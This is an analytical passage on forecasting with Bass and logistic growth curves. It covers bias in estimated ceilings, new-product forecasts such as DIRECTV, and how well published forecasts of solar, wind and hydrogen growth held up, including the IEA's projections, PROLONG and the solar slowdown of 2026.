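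The main obstacle is estimating the ceiling, as the two curves with the same beginning showed. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) tried to explain why the ceiling in published Bass fits is so often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last year of data. They refitted the model to 12 innovations, adding later observations each time. When the number of adopters rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, and the imitation term q fell by about 10 percent.

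If that rate holds, the estimated ceiling rises by about 40 percent while the number of adopters doubles. Estimates of the world's ultimate oil recovery rose in much the same way. A growing market could raise the estimated ceiling, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also generated artificial data from Bass curves with a fixed ceiling. The estimates from these data rose by about the same amount, even though the model was exactly right.

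Estimates of the Bass model's three parameters are biased because a short, noisy series contains too little information to determine them. The bias gets worse with more noise, fewer data points and a greater distance between the latest observation and the true ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. Peak sales are roughly mq/4, where m is the ceiling, so these two errors almost cancel at the peak (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), but the estimate of total sales is still 20 percent too low. This is one reason a forecaster can get the peak about right and still badly underestimate the sales that follow it.

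When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried models with more parameters on six of the innovations, the estimates drifted more. A fixed upward correction would not be safe either. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) fitted a more general curve that can skew to either side, and found that the direction of the skew determines the direction in which the estimates drift.

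Debecker and Modis found a similar margin for logistic fits, 20 percent on either side of the estimated ceiling, but the Bass results suggest that the true ceiling is more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

### Ceilings and growth rates from outside the series

A forecaster can avoid this bias by taking the ceiling from another source. For colour television, the number of American homes would have been a much better ceiling than any estimated from the sales figures, and for hybrid corn, 100 percent of the corn land would eventually have proved right. But such a figure is often only an upper bound. Plastic could in principle have replaced most of the metal in a car, but a forecaster who set its ceiling at 100 percent would have been badly wrong.

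Before a product launches there are no sales to fit, so the parameters of its growth curve have to come from other sources. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, recommend the model when a company has some early sales or when the product resembles earlier ones whose adoption is on record. The second case applied to the American satellite television service DIRECTV in 1992, two years before it opened. Its forecasters took some of the Bass parameters from a survey of potential customers' intentions and the rest from analogous products. *DIRECTV*, by Bass and three colleagues, reports that the forecast compared well with actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. The forecast was about 9.4 million subscribers for mid-1999, when the service had just under 10 million, but it was about a quarter too low in the first two years.

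An error of 6 percent after five years is smaller than in most forecasts in this field, but this is one case, and companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts. Subscriptions were still rising steeply in 1999, so the result tests the predicted speed of adoption but provides little evidence about the ceiling.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that durable goods that took longer to get from development to the shops had a lower p and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding this incubation time to a Bass forecast made it significantly more accurate in the early years, when sales data are scarcest.

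Companies that launch many similar products can use their own sales records to forecast new ones. *Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves* (Hu, Acimovic and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on orders for 170 Dell computer products. The method groups past products with similar sales histories and uses a group's typical curve to forecast a new product. Its average error was about 9 percent lower than that of Dell's own forecasts at launch. Triangles and trapezoids gave the best forecasts, ahead of Bass curves.

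## Forecasts of solar and wind power

Solar and wind power are the main current test of logistic forecasting because both are still growing fast and nobody knows where they will level off. In 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected solar power to remain negligible for fifty years. By 2025 it supplied over 8 percent of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and its output had more than doubled in three years. Evans reports that the combined share of wind and solar rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 15 percent in 2024.

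Most of the forecasts concern capacity, the maximum power that all the installed panels or turbines can generate. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. Over a year, the world's solar panels average only about an eighth of their capacity because of night and cloud.

### A ceiling of 1.8 terawatts

Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity up to 2015, when it totalled 662 GW. The curve for the two combined levelled off at about 1.6 TW around 2030. For a more optimistic version, they treated industry associations' forecasts up to 2020 as data, fitted wind and solar separately, and summed the upper estimates of the two ceilings to get 1.8 TW. They saw these results as an early warning that the world would miss its climate goals.

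The table compares the 95 percent confidence ranges for their ceilings with the capacity that the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) counted at the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *IRENA*. All figures are in GW.

| | Ceiling from data to 2015 | Ceiling with industry forecasts to 2020 | Capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 314–397 | 665–851 | 2,391 |
| Wind | 640–832 | 887–984 | 1,291 |
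| Both | 1,218–1,633 | up to 1,835 | 3,682 |

World solar and wind capacity passed 1.8 TW in 2022 and was twice that three years later. Solar capacity alone was by then six times the highest ceiling estimated for it from data to 2015. The forecast of yearly additions was even further off. The combined curve implies that additions peaked at about 105 GW in 2016 and fell to about 25 GW by 2025, but IRENA (2026) counted 511 GW of new solar and 159 GW of new wind capacity in 2025.

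Hansen and colleagues took a fall in the percentage growth rate as a clear sign of logistic growth. The fall was statistically significant for wind, but solar showed no downward trend over the whole period, only a marked drop after 2010. Percentage growth can also slow when no ceiling is near, as with world oil production. Rypdal (2018), in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, compared exponential and logistic curves with growth as a power of time, which has no ceiling, and concluded that the historical data alone could not show which was right.

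The fits themselves were a reason to doubt the forecasts. The separate ceilings for wind and solar add up to at most 1,229 GW, which barely reaches the bottom of the range for the combined fit to the same data. Adding five years of industry forecasts to the data doubled the solar ceiling. The confidence ranges did not reflect this sensitivity because they cover only the error in fitting a logistic curve.

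Hansen and colleagues checked the method on older technologies. Logistic curves fitted to data from before 1985 predicted the eventual ceilings of world nuclear power and European hydropower to within 20 percent. By 1985, however, nuclear capacity had reached two thirds of its ceiling, and European hydropower had passed its midpoint in the 1960s. Both records therefore already showed growth slowing, unlike the world's solar record in 2015.

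### The International Energy Agency's flat lines

The IEA's projections, which have influenced governments far more than any logistic fit, were also too low. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that annual solar installations would stay about the same or fall.

| Edition | Projection | Implied additions per year | Additions at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Just over 600 GW in 2035 | About 22 GW | 30 GW in 2011 | Reached in about 2019 |
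| 2018 | About 2,500 GW in 2040 | About 90 GW | About 100 GW in 2017 | Reached in about 2025 |
| 2025 | Roughly level additions to 2035 | About 540 GW | About 600 GW in 2025 | Too early to judge |

Constant additions make capacity rise in a straight line. Each edition in effect assumed that solar power had just reached the midpoint of its logistic curve, where growth is fastest, and would keep growing at that rate. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of replacing ageing panels and turbines, also found that the IEA's scenarios had consistently underestimated solar growth.

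The IEA says its main scenario, which follows stated policies, is not a forecast. Part of the shortfall did arise because governments kept adding support, but the modellers also underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from the models that inform climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and never exceeded 6 percent, while actual costs fell by 15 percent a year. Many of the models set a minimum cost, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

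The IEA's short-term solar forecasts have recently done well. In October 2025 the agency expected additions of close to 600 GW that year (pv magazine USA, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). It expected just over 500 GW for 2026 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*). It first counted 605 GW for 2025 and later 634 GW, and it now expects 547 GW for 2026 (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026).

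(Counts of solar capacity differ because some bodies measure the direct current from the panels and others the smaller alternating current that reaches the grid. For China in 2025, the IEA counted close to 370 GW and the Chinese government just over 315 GW. For the world, the industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, where IRENA counted 511.)

### Falling costs and an assumed S-curve

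Way and colleagues forecast costs with Wright's law, under which unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production. Suppose costs drop by a fifth each time cumulative production doubles. Costs then fall by 11 percent a year if cumulative production grows by 44 percent a year, but by less than 6 percent if it grows by 20 percent. Costs therefore fall more slowly as growth slows along an S-curve.

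They added a random error to the law and estimated its size from each technology's own history, so each forecast is a probability distribution. Earlier work had tested this method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and found that the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Most hold-out tests of growth curves are much smaller.

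The S-curves for deployment come from scenarios. In the fastest one, solar, wind and batteries grow for about a decade at rates "somewhat slower" than their long-run averages, which are 44 percent a year for solar and 23 percent for wind. They then take over most of the energy system, and their growth slows to 2 percent a year, the assumed growth rate of energy demand. Total demand is therefore the ceiling, and Way and colleagues chose when solar and wind approach it. They attach no probability to any of the scenarios.

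The model includes uncertainty only in costs. In the fast scenario, solar electricity in 2050 costs between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour, with 95 percent confidence. The fast transition has about an 80 percent chance of being cheaper than keeping fossil fuels, and the expected saving is between $5 trillion and $12 trillion, depending on how much weight future costs get.

The researchers used actual later production to check each cost forecast, so their tests support those forecasts but not the growth scenarios. The forecasts show how cheap solar power will probably become if it grows. Costs have kept falling, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), but growth has been slower than in the fast scenario. IRENA reports that solar capacity grew by 27 percent in 2025 and wind by 14 percent, and the IEA's forecast for 2026 implies just under 20 percent for solar.

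### The fastest growth in each country

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, estimated the maximum speed at which solar and wind power grow. They fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to the output of each source in each of the 60 largest electricity markets, starting once the source supplied 1 percent of the country's electricity, and measured growth as a percentage of total supply. They then compared the steepest slopes of the curves and did not treat the fitted ceilings as forecasts. The steepest slope depends much less on the choice of formula than the ceiling does, and it can be read from the data once a country has passed the curve's midpoint.

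Most of the countries with enough data seemed to have already passed their point of fastest growth. At that point, they typically added 0.8 percent of total electricity supply a year from onshore wind and 0.6 percent from solar. The middle half of countries ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 percent for wind and 0.4 to 0.9 percent for solar. These ranges are the study's only measure of uncertainty, and they describe past differences between countries, not the chances of future outcomes.

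*Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, a summary by the same researchers published by the Breakthrough Institute, reports that the fastest annual growth was 2.6 percent of national electricity supply for wind, in Ireland, and 1.8 percent for solar, in Chile. Among large countries, solar grew fastest in Japan, at 1.1 percent. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5 °C needed solar to grow by more than 1.4 percent of world electricity supply a year. Countries that started late had not grown faster, so Cherp and colleagues thought the whole world would find it hard to match the fastest countries.

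The world has since passed Japan's record. The IEA puts world solar output in 2025 at about 2,800 terawatt-hours, 600 more than in 2024. If 2,800 was just over 8 percent of world electricity, the increase was at least 1.7 percent of it. That is nearly three times the typical national maximum of 2021 and almost equal to Chile's maximum, though it is one year's growth and not the slope of a fitted curve.

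### Hydrogen and a ceiling set by policy

Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, had almost no historical data to fit in 2022. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (2022), Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues therefore took each parameter of the logistic equation from other sources.

- The starting capacity in 2023 came from lists of announced projects. They assumed that projects under construction would open on time, along with about 30 percent of those still at the study stage. This gave an average of 3.5 GW worldwide.
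- The growth rate came from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, the years of their fastest percentage growth. The world average was 39 percent a year.
- The ceiling came from government targets, announced projects and climate scenarios. It rises over time, from 254 GW in 2030 to 3,600 GW in 2050.

They objected to both usual ways of setting a ceiling. A ceiling fitted to past data can be too low if growth has only slowed temporarily, as Hansen's was. Fixing the ceiling in advance requires assuming that there will be customers, which is reasonable for electricity but not for hydrogen.

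They then drew the starting capacity and growth rate at random many times and plotted the resulting curves. In 2030, 95 percent of the curves were below the target. In 2040, the middle half of them ranged from 246 to 1,121 GW. Around 2045 the curves split into two groups, with capacity either still low or already close to the target, because fast S-curves pass between those levels in a few years. The ranges leave out the important uncertainty about whether governments will pay for the targets, since every curve approaches the same targets either way.

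The assumed starting capacity was too high. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects and found that companies finished on schedule only 7 percent of the capacity announced for 2023. The IEA counted about 1.4 GW worldwide at the end of that year, below the middle half of the assumed range. At 39 percent growth a year, starting that low delays the whole curve by almost three years.

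### Thirteen thousand simulated worlds

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) extended Cherp's approach to a forecast for the world, using a model called PROLONG. They found that national growth often comes in pulses. A country's additions peak and fall, so it looks as if growth has passed its midpoint, and then a new policy sets off another rise. In Australia, China, Greece and the Netherlands, growth after the first pulse was faster than before.

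1. Find the year in which each country's growth took off and discard the erratic years before it.
2. Fit a logistic curve to the rest, and record its growth rate k and, for countries past a midpoint, the fastest yearly growth G.
3. Simulate 13,000 artificial worlds of 150 countries. Each country follows a single S-curve or two in succession, with random noise.
4. Cut the simulated national records short and train a machine-learning program to predict the whole world's k and G from them.
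5. Give the program the real national records, and read off a range of values for the real world.

The peak-rate formula, G = kL/4, then gives the ceiling L. Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating this ceiling as a firm estimate, because the fitted value shifted whenever they added data, while the peak growth rate G was fairly stable. Percentiles of the simulated outcomes show the uncertainty.

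They compared PROLONG with simpler methods by giving each one data up to 2015 and asking for the share of world electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential curve's forecasts were too high, unlike Hansen's and the IEA's, which were too low. For solar power, the logistic curve had a larger proportional error than the exponential, forecasting less than a third of the actual share. PROLONG also came closer than the IEA's scenarios from the same years. The comparison is somewhat favourable to PROLONG, because Jakhmola and colleagues built the pulses into the model after seeing them in the record, and for each technology they kept the version that did best in such tests. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's test on data for 1900 to 1920 had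 the same weakness.

For solar power, the median forecast is 12.3 percent of world electricity in 2030 and 21 percent in 2050. Half of the simulated outcomes for 2050 lie between 15 and 29 percent. The median curve, which starts from 2023 data, gives about 7 percent for 2025, but the actual share was over 8 percent. If solar output keeps rising by 600 terawatt-hours a year and electricity demand by 3.5 percent a year, the share in 2030 will be about 15 percent, at the top of the middle half of the simulated outcomes for that year.

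### The fall in 2026

Solar installations are set to fall in 2026 for the first time in more than a decade, even though the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz made imported gas more expensive, which should have favoured solar power. Øvrebø reports that the IEA expects a drop of 14 percent. The research company BloombergNEF lowered its forecast for the year from 649 GW in August to 584 GW in October (*BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026) and 556 GW at the end of November.

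The main cause is a change of policy in China. Until 2025 Chinese solar farms received fixed payments for their electricity, but now they must sell it in competitive auctions or on the open market, at much lower prices. Many developers hurried to finish projects before the new rules applied, which raised the total for 2025. According to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW. That 140 GW fall is larger than the 87 GW fall the IEA expects worldwide, so installations elsewhere have at least not fallen. High gas prices may have helped them, but no figures yet isolate that effect.

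BloombergNEF also thinks that several large markets are close to saturation. Solar farms there have to switch off more often at midday to protect the grid, and electricity prices at that hour are falling. The Global Solar Council's *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) lists congested grids and too little storage among the reasons for cutting its 2030 forecast from the 7.1 TW it gave a year earlier. Hansen and colleagues explained in 2017 that panels cost almost nothing to run and all produce at the same hours, so each new one lowers the price paid for the output of the others. They were right about this mechanism, but it began to slow world growth only after capacity had far exceeded their ceiling.

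### Evidence of a midpoint

Solar power may have passed its midpoint in 2025, the record year for additions. According to SolarPower Europe figures reported by PV Tech, yearly additions grew by 85 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, and the association expects them to fall in 2026. This is better evidence than Hansen and colleagues had, because it is about additions themselves rather than the percentage growth of total capacity.

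One fall in yearly additions is not enough to show that growth has passed its midpoint. China's solar additions fell from 53 GW in 2017 to 30 GW in 2019 after the government cut subsidies, but by 2025 they were ten times their 2019 level. Jakhmola and colleagues detected a midpoint for onshore wind in data up to 2023, but world wind additions reached a record in 2025.

The possibilities would be much easier to tell apart with a forecast for 2030. SolarPower Europe counted just over 3 TW of solar capacity worldwide at the end of 2025. If that was the midpoint, the ceiling is about 6 TW, and a symmetric logistic curve with a peak of 634 GW a year has additions falling to about 245 GW in 2030. The IEA expects additions of 632 GW that year and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. SolarPower Europe's medium scenario has 6.6 TW in place by then, which is above the ceiling. Additions near 250 GW would be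 strong evidence that growth passed its midpoint in about 2025, and additions near 600 GW would rule out a symmetric curve with that midpoint.

Jakhmola and colleagues also check the midpoint by refitting the curve as each new year of data arrives and dividing the latest value by the fitted ceiling. If the ratio rises above 50 percent and stays there, the midpoint is probably real. If it falls back, the ceiling has risen and a new pulse of growth has begun. A real midpoint should also mean that the fall in additions lasts after China's new market rules have settled and extends to most other large markets. The evidence would be stronger still if additions kept falling where batteries are cheap enough to move midday power into the evening, because storage is the most obvious way for growth to resume.

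Growth in solar's market share may also peak at a different time from growth in its capacity. If solar output grows by a constant 600 terawatt-hours a year while electricity demand grows by 3.5 percent a year, solar's share rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year now but by only about 1 point a year in 2030. Growth in its share would then have peaked even though companies were installing as many panels as ever. In PROLONG's median curve, which forecasts shares, solar's share grows fastest in about 2028.
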